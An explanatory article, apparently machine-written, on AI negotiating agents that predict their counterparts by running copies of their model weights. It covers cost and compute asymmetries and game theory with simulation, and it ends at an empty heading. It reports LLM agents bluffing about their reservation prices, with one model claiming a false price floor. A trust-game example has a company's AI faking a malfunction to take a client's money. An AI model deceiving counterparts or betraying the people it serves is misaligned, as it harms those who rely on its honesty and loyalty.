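# Predicting a counterpart by running copies of its weights, and what happens when the two sides have unequal compute

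## What it means to run a copy of a counterpart

People and firms have begun to hand negotiations to AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to exchange messages with the other side and to make, accept or refuse offers for an owner. The model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training. Weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. If a seller has the weights of the model inside a buyer's agent, the seller can run the same model on its own machines before the real negotiation starts, make it an offer, note the answer, then wipe the conversation and try a different offer.

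The party that runs the copy is the simulator, the agent whose copy it runs is the simulated agent, and one run on one possible offer is a rehearsal. The two sides are rarely in the same position. In an access asymmetry, one side holds the other's weights while keeping its own private. In a compute asymmetry, one side has enough hardware to run the other's model many times, while the other cannot do the same in return. The side with access may lack compute. For example, a small firm can download a model whose weights a large company has published but not have the machines to run it. The party with more hardware may not be able to predict the other, and it is even less certain that it would profit from doing so.

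### Why a bargainer cannot simply ask

A party's reservation price is the worst terms it would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. But a seller who knew the buyer's limit would ask for just under $2, so the buyer has good reason to claim the limit is $1.20.

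Bargains can fail even between parties who reason well, when one doesn't know the least the other will accept. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100, either of which can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If one state knew the least the other would accept, it would demand the rest and get it without a fight. When it doesn't know, a larger demand gains more if accepted but makes war more likely, and under broad conditions the best demand carries some risk of war.

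The first state cannot learn its opponent's resolve just by asking. If it softened its demand after hearing a tough statement, every opponent, resolute or not, would make the toughest statement available, and the statement would carry no information. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little in Berlin. Fearon acknowledges that a signal can be informative if a less resolute state would be reluctant to send it, as with mobilising an army, but such signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

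Language models also bluff in negotiations. In one trial by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7, playing a seller, told the buyer it could not go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread. Its reservation price was $1.32, and the loaf sold for $2.30. Across five models, when one agent knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own, a judge model scored the better-informed agent's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but not technically false.

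A simulator can get around a counterpart's bluffing by running a copy, ignoring what the copy says about its limit, and watching which offers it accepts. In Fearon's model, a state also learns something about the other state's limit from how the other reacts to a demand, but only after making the demand, and the reaction may be war. When a copy refuses an offer, the simulator loses some computing time.

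### What goes into a copy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The rule might always take the most likely token, or it might draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. With random draws, the same agent can accept an offer on one run and refuse the identically worded offer on the next. Rehearsing an offer with a copy therefore usually measures how often the agent accepts it.

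A model's context is the text it starts from, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. For an agent, the article lists system instructions, tools, outside data, the messages so far, and notes that the agent wrote earlier and has pulled back in. None of this is in the weights. After reviewing how regulators and researchers use the terms, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, similarly define the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus everything around it.

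A faithful copy needs the weights, the code that runs them, the context and the sampling rule. Even then, small differences arise. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that hardware, software versions and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) can change what a model produces.

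The simulator also needs the right file. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn what the other will do. They warn that the other player could hand over fake code, or change the code after sharing it.

### Asking the agent, renting the model, holding the weights

The simplest way to learn how an agent responds is to negotiate with it, but every question is then part of the real negotiation, and the other side can react to it. In one test item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay loyal to the people they represent, the owner of a used car asks $15,000, will accept no less than $12,000, and tells the agent to end the conversation politely if the buyer offers less than $11,500. A buyer who offers $11,000 just to see how the agent responds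 loses the chance to buy the car.

If the agent runs on a commercial model, the buyer can rent the same model from its provider and hold as many fresh conversations as it will pay for. The provider will know about these conversations, but the car's owner won't. The rented model may also differ from the one the agent runs on. Michaelov and colleagues describe services that sometimes change versions without announcing it, put hidden instructions before the user's text and do not disclose their sampling rules. On a test that asked whether a number was prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.

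Researchers who audit AI systems call this black-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that providers sometimes also return the probability of an output.

Holding the weights removes most of these limits. The version stays fixed, nobody else sees the trials, and the simulator can run as many as its hardware allows, though that can be a severe limit when the other side's model is large.

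Having the weights also gives the simulator exact probabilities. If the agent's next token is either "accept" or "refuse", the simulator can read the probability of each directly from the model's output. A simulator that sees only replies has to estimate that probability by sampling, and 80 acceptances in 100 rehearsals leave a standard error of about four percentage points. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that safety testers can likewise estimate a model's behaviour more accurately from its probabilities than from repeated sampling. Asking the model how likely it is to accept can't replace this, because the number it writes may not match the probability it assigns.

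The advantage shrinks for models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they decide. The probability of acceptance is then a sum over every chain the model might write. There are too many to add up, so the simulator goes back to sampling runs and counting how many end in acceptance.

A program can also search for a good offer automatically. It can propose an offer, run it on the copy, record the result and propose a better one, repeating this for hours and varying the wording and the order of concessions as well as the price. The weights also provide gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly, and the program can use them to choose which wordings to try next.

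### Four prices

All the numbers in this example are invented. A seller has goods that cost it 50 and will make the buyer's agent one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller has the agent's weights and, for now, its full context. It offers each of four prices to many copies of the agent, then estimates the expected profit at each price by multiplying the profit by the share of copies that accept.

| Price asked | Copies that accept | Profit if accepted | Expected profit |
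|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 10 | 9.5 |
| 70 | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| 80 | 40% | 30 | 12 |
| 90 | 5% | 40 | 2 |

The seller asks 70 and still loses the sale one time in five, because it has learned the odds but cannot predict the live agent's particular draw.

The choice depends on how accurately the seller has measured the acceptance rates. Asking 80 would beat asking 70 if more than about 53% of copies accepted it, since 30 × 0.533 = 16. After 100 rehearsals at 80, the standard error on the measured 40% acceptance rate is about five points, so a true rate of 53% is unlikely. After ten rehearsals it is about fifteen points, and the seller could easily rank the two prices wrongly.

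A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other player does. Among these four prices, 70 is the seller's best response to this buyer's agent. But this pair of strategies is not stable. If the goods are worth 100 to the buyer, the agent gives up a gain of 30 each time it refuses 70, so its owner would do better with an agent that always accepts 70. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. One example is a seller who asks 70 and a buyer who accepts only prices up to 70. The same holds if 70 is replaced by 60 or any other price between 50 and 100. The definition gives no basis for choosing among these equilibria, so two parties who know everything about each other can still disagree over the price.

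One side can try to settle the dispute by committing, which means fixing an action or policy in advance so that the other side must respond to it. If the buyer's owner commits the agent to refusing any price above 60, and the seller sees and believes this rule, the seller's best response is to ask 60. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) gives the example of an agent that commits never to accept less than half of a contested resource. The model assumes that such commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information in Fearon's sense. A seller who rehearses on a true copy of the buyer would see the rule in effect, and a buyer who expects such rehearsals may choose its rule accordingly.

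Knowing the other side's limit is also little use to a bargainer that handles the knowledge badly. In grocery negotiations run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the better-informed agent did worse. When the seller knew both reservation prices and the buyer knew only its own, the buyer's share of the gains from trade exceeded the seller's by 17 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. When the buyer was the informed party, the seller came out ahead by 25 to 36 points. They explain that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed one drifted towards it. These were off-the-shelf models haggling over ten cheap goods, with no rehearsal. A seller that simply picks the best row of a table like the one above would not drift in this way, so the result probably reflects how those models haggle more than the value of the information.

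### What the weights leave out

The seller in the table had the buyer's full context, which is the part it is least likely to have in practice. The car owner's $12,000 floor is in a briefing written for one sale, and the agents in the grocery experiments also got their reservation prices from their instructions. The weights are the same for every customer of the model and contain no one's floor. A copy without the briefing has no price limit, so the simulator has to write its own guess at the briefing. Guessing the number correctly may not be enough, because the car owner's agent should go as low as $12,000 only if the buyer is clearly serious and has walked away from other options.

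How much the weights then help the seller depends on how strictly the buyer's agent follows its limit. Suppose the agent accepts any price up to its limit and nothing above it, and the seller, whose cost is again 50, thinks limits of 65, 75 and 85 are equally likely (these numbers are also invented). Asking 60 earns 10 for certain. Asking 70 earns 20 two times in three, or 13.3 on average, and asking 80 earns 30 one time in three, or 10 on average. Of these three prices, 70 is the best, and the seller can work that out on paper. Running the copy with each guessed limit would only show it accepting prices up to that limit. Running the copy is useful when the agent doesn't follow its limit so strictly, for example when it gives way under pressure or refuses good offers because of how the other side phrased them.

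The seller can also use the weights to update its estimate of the buyer's limit once the live agent starts talking. Suppose the agent opens with an offer of 55 without mentioning its limit, and the seller finds that the copy makes that offer in 10% of runs with a limit of 65, 20% with a limit of 75 and 70% with a limit of 85. Since the three limits had looked equally likely, Bayes' rule now gives them probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. Asking 70 has an expected gain of 20 × 0.9 = 18 and asking 80 has an expected gain of 30 × 0.7 = 21, so the seller raises its price.

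*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) treats this kind of inference as a security vulnerability, because encrypting an agent's budget does not hide the pattern of its offers. It proposes adding calibrated randomness to the agent's moves to limit what an observer can learn from them. Its evidence is 3,000 synthetic negotiations generated from its own model, so it does not show how much a deployed language model reveals.

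## What rehearsal costs when the models differ in size

The seller who tried four prices on copies of a buyer's agent ran those trials for free, but in practice running a large model costs money. The bill for a set of rehearsals is:

cost = offers × samples per offer × tokens per sample × price per token

The tokens per sample are everything the copy writes before it finishes its answer, including any reasoning that the other side never sees.

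Suppose a small firm is about to negotiate with a large company. The company's agent runs on Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters (weights) from the French developer Mistral, and the firm's agent runs on the much smaller Mistral Small 4. The firm can easily get the larger model, because Mistral published its weights in late October 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral also rents the model out for $2.10 per million tokens written and $0.70 per million tokens read. Rereading text that its servers have already processed costs $0.07 per million tokens (Mistral, 2026).

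Suppose the firm tests 50 offers on 100 copies each, and each copy writes 1,500 tokens. The 5,000 rehearsals produce 7.5 million tokens, which cost $15.75. Each copy also reads its instructions and the conversation so far. If these come to 3,000 tokens, the copies read 15 million tokens, which adds $10.50 at the full price or about $1 at the price for repeated text. The total is between $17 and $26.

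The firm does not need to test most of those 50 offers. If the offers are prices in ascending order and the agent accepts less often as the price rises, the firm can look for the highest price that at least half the copies accept. It repeatedly tests the middle price and discards the half of the range that cannot contain the answer. Six tests narrow 50 prices to one and cost $1.89 at 100 samples each. That price may not be the most profitable. In the four-price example, the seller did best at a price that 80% of copies accepted. If expected profit rises to a single peak and then falls, the firm can find the peak by comparing pairs of prices, which takes about eight tests and costs $2.52.

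Measuring acceptance rates more precisely adds more to the cost than testing more offers. The standard error of a measured acceptance rate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of samples. For an even chance of acceptance and 100 samples, it is about five percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes 25 times as many samples, which brings the cost to $394 for the 50-offer search and $47 for the six-offer search.

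For the used car with a $12,000 floor, all of these sums are small. For the bag of rice, where the two sides have one dollar to divide, even the $1.89 search costs more than the whole gain from trade. The search could still be worthwhile for a seller who expects to meet 10,000 buyers whose agents run on the same model with similar instructions, because one search would cover all of them.

### Conversations with several turns

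Those figures cover one offer and one reply. A longer negotiation with d turns and b replies worth considering at each turn has b^d possible conversations. The table shows the cost of generating all of them when b is 10 and every message, from either side, takes 1,500 tokens at $2.10 per million. When several conversations share an opening, the table counts it once. It leaves out the cost of reading.

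| Turns | Messages to generate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | $0.35 |
| 4 | 11,110 | $35 |
| 6 | 1,111,110 | $3,500 |
| 8 | 111,111,110 | $350,000 |

Each extra turn multiplies the compute needed by ten, so having a thousand times more compute lets a party that searches this way look only three turns further ahead.

A simulator can avoid exploring most of the tree if it already has a plan for its own side, such as opening at 90 and coming down by 5 after each refusal. It can play the plan against 100 copies and average the results. At six turns of 1,500 tokens per conversation, this costs $1.89 per plan. The accuracy of the average depends on how many conversations the simulator samples, not on how many are possible. Finding the best plan is much harder than scoring a given one, because the number of plans also grows very fast with the number of turns. In practice a simulator would score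 a few dozen sensible plans and choose the best of them.

### Holding the model at all

A party that wants to keep its rehearsals private has to run the model on machines it controls, and then memory matters as much as price.

Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the model into specialised subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, along with one that is always active. Only about 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters are active for each token. The active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic a rehearsal takes, but the machine still has to keep all 1.05 trillion readily accessible because the next token may need different experts.

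At one byte per parameter, the model takes up over a terabyte. Storing most of the weights in four bits reduces that to about 610 GB (Spider's Web, *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo*, 2026). Stanciuc notes that this version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 data-centre processors. A gaming computer typically has 16 to 32 GB of main memory, plus some on its graphics card.

Volunteers have compressed the model further, to about 298 GB. Hugging Face's staff ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, generating the 7.5 million tokens of the 50-offer search one after another would take nearly six days, and the six-offer search about 17 hours. A firm could run either search before the talks open, but not between messages in response to an unexpected proposal.

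The large company has a much easier job predicting its smaller counterpart. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and its file is 242 GB (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*). Any machine that holds the 610 GB version of Large 4 has room for it. Going by active parameters, each token should take roughly a ninth of the computing that Large 4 needs, although market prices don't follow that ratio exactly.

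The company can thus run a copy of the firm's model in private, on hardware it already owns, to predict what the firm's agent will do, whereas the firm needs to buy or rent far bigger machines to do the same. Renting nearly closes the gap, because it costs only $17 to $26. In a short negotiation between agents on published models, the company's larger compute therefore protects it very little, and its private briefing protects it better.

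### How the simulated side can change the bill

Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a player, Alice, who can pay a fixed cost to analyse the robot that another player, Bob, sends to act for him. Their analysis assumes that neither player can change this cost, but they point out that Bob could influence it. If he and Alice are adversaries, he might withhold details of the robot or deliberately make it hard to analyse. If he wants her trust, he might make the robot easier to understand or pay part of her costs.

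Bob can also let his agent think for longer. Large 4 has low, medium and high reasoning modes, and a copy has to run in the same mode as the live agent to give the same answers. Suppose Bob's agent writes 15,000 tokens before each reply instead of 1,500. This costs him an extra three cents per reply in the live negotiation. Alice's 50-offer search now costs $157.50 instead of $15.75, because she pays for the extra reasoning in all 5,000 rehearsals. The longer reasoning also slows her down, which may hurt her more than the expense if she is rehearsing during the talks. A rich opponent would still pay, so this tactic mainly deters opponents for whom the deal is small or time is short.

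Bob can also raise Alice's cost by hiding his agent's design. Without the briefing, Alice has to repeat the search for each version of it that she thinks plausible, so ten guesses raise the cost from $15.75 to $157.50, and the real briefing may not be among them. If Bob keeps the weights private as well, she can't run a true copy at any price, and has to rent the model, if its developer offers it, or use an imitation.

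Kovařík and colleagues doubt that Bob could bring Alice's cost to zero even by paying her to simulate him, because she would be tempted to do less work than he paid for and keep part of the money. In the priced example, Bob might give her $15.75 to test 50 offers with 100 samples each. If she ran only 25 samples per offer, she would keep $11.81, and her standard error would double to about ten points. Bob would have trouble detecting this because he sees only the offer she makes.

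A fixed fee that reveals the other side's whole strategy is therefore a simplification. Kovařík and colleagues mention models closer to sampling, such as oracle games, in which a player's chance of learning the other's move depends on how much it pays. With rehearsals, the fee buys an estimate of the strategy, and each further sample improves that estimate by less than the one before.

### Open and closed weights

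Mistral publishes Large 4's weights, so the firm can copy the company's agent. If the company had used a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers, the firm could at best have rented access to it. The company could still have rehearsed on the firm's open model, so the two sides would have had unequal access even with equal hardware.

The closed side also tends to have the more capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on its index of model capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. In autumn 2026 it found longer lags in cyber capabilities (6 to 7 months) and in reasoning about photographs of furniture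 assembly (about 7 months).

The overall figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are private, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them on open models often rent those models from outside companies, and a poorly run copy would score lower. None of these tests measures bargaining, so a lag of some months is only indirect evidence about who would do better in a negotiation.

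Both asymmetries often favour the same side, because the developers of the strongest closed models also have very large amounts of computing power. But most owners of agents are customers of those developers. A one-person business that rents a closed model benefits from secret weights without owning any hardware, because even a much larger opponent cannot download its agent. The developer holds the weights and usually sees the instructions its customers send, so it could copy their agents more faithfully than anyone else. Whether the larger party can predict the smaller one therefore depends a good deal on whose model the smaller one uses.

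Published weights also become cheaper to run over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match frontier performance within a year or less. A party with little compute can therefore run a model about as capable as last year's best. But to predict a particular counterpart, it needs a model that makes the same choices, and an equally capable model may not.

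### Predicting without a full copy

The closest substitute for a full copy is a compressed one, but a simulation must give the same answer as the counterpart to the same offer, even when that answer is a mistake. NVIDIA compressed its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra from 1,121 GB to 352 GB and reported that the smaller version matched the original's accuracy on nearly every benchmark. This is good evidence that the compressed model is as capable, but weaker evidence that it gives the same answers, since two models that each get 80 out of 100 questions right can disagree on as many as 40.

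Heavier compression is riskier. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, describes versions of Large 4 as small as 233 GB and says nobody has published a measurement of what they lose. Mistral warns users of the four-bit version of Small 4 to expect lower performance on long contexts, and a negotiation with a detailed briefing and many messages is one. The firm should still use the compressed version if the company's agent runs on it.

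Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding models up, offers another shortcut. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces with its own token. In the standard version, the large model accepts guesses with probabilities chosen so that the final text has exactly the same distribution as if it had worked alone. Mistral supplies a draft model for Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, and its example settings have the draft model guess three tokens at a time. If the large model had a 70% chance of accepting each guess, each pass would yield about 2.5 tokens on average instead of one.

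A simulator that has the large model can therefore rehearse faster without losing any accuracy. The draft model is much less useful to someone who lacks the large one. Mistral's draft model cannot run alone because it is a type called Eagle, which makes its guesses from the large model's internal calculations. Other draft models are complete small models that can run alone, but a high rate of accepted guesses does not prove that such a model predicts the large one well.

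In the four-price example, 40% of copies of the buyer's agent accepted a price of 80, and the seller did best to ask 70, for an expected profit of 16. Suppose the seller uses a small imitator instead, and it accepts 80 in 55% of runs. In speculative decoding, the chance that the large model keeps the small model's guess equals the overlap between their probabilities, which is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities. At the word that settles the deal, the overlap is 40% for "accept" plus 45% for "refuse", or 85%. If the two models agree perfectly on the other 199 tokens of a 200-token reply, their average overlap is above 99.9%.

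The seller now expects to earn 30 × 0.55 = 16.5 by asking 80, compared with 16 at a price of 70, so it asks 80. The real agent accepts 40% of the time, so the seller earns 12 on average, a quarter less than it would have earned by asking 70. Token agreement can hide this kind of error because most tokens in a message are greetings, grammar and repeated facts, which a small model predicts easily, and only a few carry the decision. It can also understate how well an imitator predicts decisions. An imitator that wrote "deal" wherever the large model wrote "we accept" would score badly and still predict every decision correctly.

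Small differences also build up over a conversation, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. If an imitator matched the real agent's move 95% of the time at each of six turns, all six moves would match about 74% of the time.

A simulator that can rent a model but not download it can distil it, if the provider's terms allow this, by collecting its replies to many offers and training a small model to imitate them. The simulator pays for this training once and can use the imitator in every later negotiation with agents on the same model. The imitator will be least reliable on offers unlike those in its training data, and a search for the best offer is likely to find such offers. The search picks the offer with the highest predicted profit, so it favours offers whose profit the imitator overestimates, as happened with the price of 80.

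The firm could also rehearse against a relative of the target. It already has Mistral Small 4, which comes from the same developer as Large 4 and needs about a ninth of the computing per token. But even an earlier version of the same model can behave quite differently. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its preview on 6 October 2026 and the release of its weights, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding in a computer terminal, rose from 28% to 41%. A firm that had rehearsed against the preview would have been studying a model that coded noticeably differently from the released one and might have bargained differently too.

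Cheap predictors are better for narrowing a search than for making the final choice. The firm could run all 50 offers on Small 4, pick the three that look most profitable, and test only those on the full model with 100 samples each. This second stage generates 450,000 tokens and costs about 95 cents. It would catch the error if Small 4 had overrated one of the three, but it would miss any offer that Small 4 had wrongly scored too low to make the list, so it would help to also test a few others chosen at random.

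## A trust game in which one side can pay to simulate the other

Simulating a counterpart before a deal can cost only a few dollars, but a counterpart that expects to be simulated may act differently, which may help or hurt the simulator. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this in two-player games where one player can pay a fixed cost, c, to learn exactly what the other will do.

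In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
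|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If there is any chance that Alice will trust the AI, Bobble earns more by having it defect. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get nothing. If q is the probability that the AI defects, trusting it earns her 25(1 − q) − 100q = 25 − 125q, which is positive only when q is below 20%.

Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, which gives Alice a third option. She can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out whether it will cooperate, then trust it if it will and walk out if it won't.

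| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

### Why Alice simulates five times in six

The ideal outcome, in which Alice always simulates and Bobble always cooperates, is not stable. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting the AI without simulating it, and if she always did that, Bobble would have it defect. So in any equilibrium where Alice simulates, both sides choose at random. Each side's odds must leave the other indifferent between its options, because a player who preferred one would choose it every time.

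Alice is indifferent when trusting blindly and simulating give her the same expected payoff. If the AI defects with probability q, trusting blindly gives her 25 − 125q on average. Simulating gives her 25(1 − q) − 7 = 18 − 25q, because she gets 25 whenever the AI would cooperate and pays the fee of 7 either way. The two are equal when 100q = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time.

Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. If it defects, it earns 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. If t is the probability that she trusts blindly, Bobble is indifferent when 150t = 25. Alice therefore trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and simulates the other 5/6.

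Alice's expected gain is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. Without the option to simulate, both would gain nothing. Alice loses her savings about 1.2% of the time, when she trusts the AI without simulating it and it defects.

Sharing the code doesn't guarantee this result. If Alice thinks Bobble will defect at least 72% of the time, even simulating it isn't worth the $7,000 cost, so she walks away without doing so. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does and has no reason to change, so this is also an equilibrium. The theory doesn't predict which of the two the players will reach.

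### Cheaper simulation does not mean more simulation

The value of information is how much more Alice would earn, before paying the fee, if she knew the AI's action when she chose. When the AI defects 7% of the time, she would earn 23.25 with this knowledge and 16.25 without it, a difference of 7, which equals the fee. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the value of information equals the fee in every equilibrium where the simulator simulates sometimes but not always. If the information were worth less than the fee, the simulator would never simulate, and if it were worth more, the simulator always would.

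This also limits how much Alice would pay to simulate. Each defection she catches saves her $100,000, so the information is worth $100,000 × q as long as she would otherwise trust the AI. Once q passes 20%, she would otherwise walk out, so the information only helps her find the occasions when the AI would have cooperated, and its value falls as q rises. It is worth at most $20,000, so she never simulates above that price.

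| Simulation cost | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's expected gain | Bobble's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $19,000 | 19% | 5/6 | $1,250 | $25,000 |

Alice simulates equally often at every price in the table, because her probability of simulating has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay her fee. A lower fee makes Bobble defect less often. At $26, the upper estimate for testing 50 offers on Mistral Large 4, Bobble would defect about once in 3,800 games, and Alice would still simulate in five out of six.

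Other games follow the same pattern. Between certain threshold costs, the simulator can keep the same strategy while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost. Each game has a finite number of thresholds, but some games with n actions per player have at least 2^n.

How often Alice simulates depends on how much Bobble could gain by defecting. If Bobble could take $300,000 instead of $150,000, she would have to simulate 11/12 of the time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives an example in which an agent earns 10 for misbehaving, 1 for behaving and nothing if a test catches it, and the simulator tests it with probability 4/5. An agent that always misbehaves earns 2 on average, more than the 1 it would earn by behaving, so this much testing is not enough to deter it.

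### When cheap simulation helps both sides

Alice and Bobble both gain because only a lack of trust was stopping a deal. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer define a generalised trust game as one where both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action first. They prove that if simulation is cheap enough, every such game gains an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game. The proof assumes that when the simulator has several equally good responses, the simulated player gets the same payoff from each.

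In the proof, the simulated player usually takes the action it would have promised and occasionally deviates. The simulator sometimes simulates and otherwise responds as if the other player takes that action. The chance of a deviation shrinks in proportion to the cost of simulating, so when that cost is very low, the simulated player takes the promised action almost every time. The theorem does not guarantee that the players will reach this equilibrium, since the old one may survive, as it does for Alice.

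The theorem applies only where a promise by the simulated player would help both sides. It does not cover many bargains, because a promise such as "I will never pay more than 60" helps the side that makes it at the other's expense.

### The simulated player moves first

If someone paid Alice to simulate, so that c was negative, she would always do it. Bobble would know that she would see its choice before responding, as if it had moved first in public. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that this happens in every game with subsidised simulation. In the trust game, Bobble then always cooperates, which benefits Alice. In other games, where moving first is an advantage, simulating gives that advantage to the other side.

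In the paper's commitment game, this can hurt the simulator. The simulator chooses Up or Down, the other player chooses Left or Right, and the simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with Left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2, and the other player gets 1. Now suppose the simulator can simulate the other player for free and always does. She plays Down if she sees Left, which gives the other player 1, and Up if she sees Right, which gives the other player 2. The other player therefore chooses Right, and the simulator's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

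When simulation is free, the old outcome, in which the simulator always plays Down without simulating, is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If there is any chance that the other player will play Right by mistake, simulating is better for her than always playing Down, because it lets her switch to Up. Once the other player expects her to simulate, it chooses Right on purpose. If simulation is subsidized, the old equilibrium disappears. If it has a small positive cost c, the old equilibrium exists alongside others in which she sometimes simulates. When c is 0.2, for example, the simulator simulates half the time in one equilibrium and otherwise plays Up, while the other player chooses Right 90% of the time. The simulator gets 0.9 and the other player gets 2. She would like to promise not to simulate, but the other player cannot check whether she keeps that promise.

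The same problem arises when firms compete. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two companies that make the same product at the same cost and choose how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one chooses first and the other sees its choice, the first makes 6 units, the second's best response is to make 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The second company earns less when it sees the first's choice because it cannot credibly ignore the extra information. When two players divide a sum of money, the better predictor can likewise end up with the smaller share.

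### Chicken, threats and meeting places

In some games the effect of simulation depends on what the players would have done without it. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different cafés. If they meet at the simulator's favourite, she gets 2 and the other person gets 1. Meeting at the other café reverses these payoffs, and if they fail to meet, both get 0. Without simulation, the game has three equilibria: both go to her favourite, both go to the other café, or each chooses at random, in which case they often miss each other and average 2/3 each. With subsidised simulation, the other person picks their own favourite and the simulator follows, so she gets 1. That is worse for her than meeting at her own favourite, the same as meeting at the other café, and better than choosing at random.

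Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer group this game with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. They describe the random equilibrium in such games as worse for both players than either of the other equilibria, which is true of the cafés but not of Chicken. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve and −10 for a crash. In the random equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and gets −0.1 on average, which is better than the −1 a driver gets by always swerving while the other goes straight. With subsidised simulation, the simulated driver goes straight, and the simulator swerves and gets −1. Apart from the subsidy, simulating therefore never helps the simulator in this version of Chicken.

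In the following threat game, each side does better being simulated than simulating the other. A threatener can commit to a damaging threat, and its target can give in or refuse. If the target gives in, it loses 1 and the threatener gains 1. If it refuses, each side loses 5. Without a threat, both get nothing. When the target simulates the threatener, the threatener commits to the threat, and the target sees this and gives in. When the threatener simulates the target, the target can adopt a policy of always refusing, and the threatener sees that it would only lose 5 by making a threat, so it makes none.

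When both players prefer the same outcome, the first-mover effect is harmless. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go for a stag, but each settles for a hare if they doubt the other will go for the stag. When simulation is subsidised, the simulated hunter goes for the stag and the simulator follows.

### Games where prediction is a weapon

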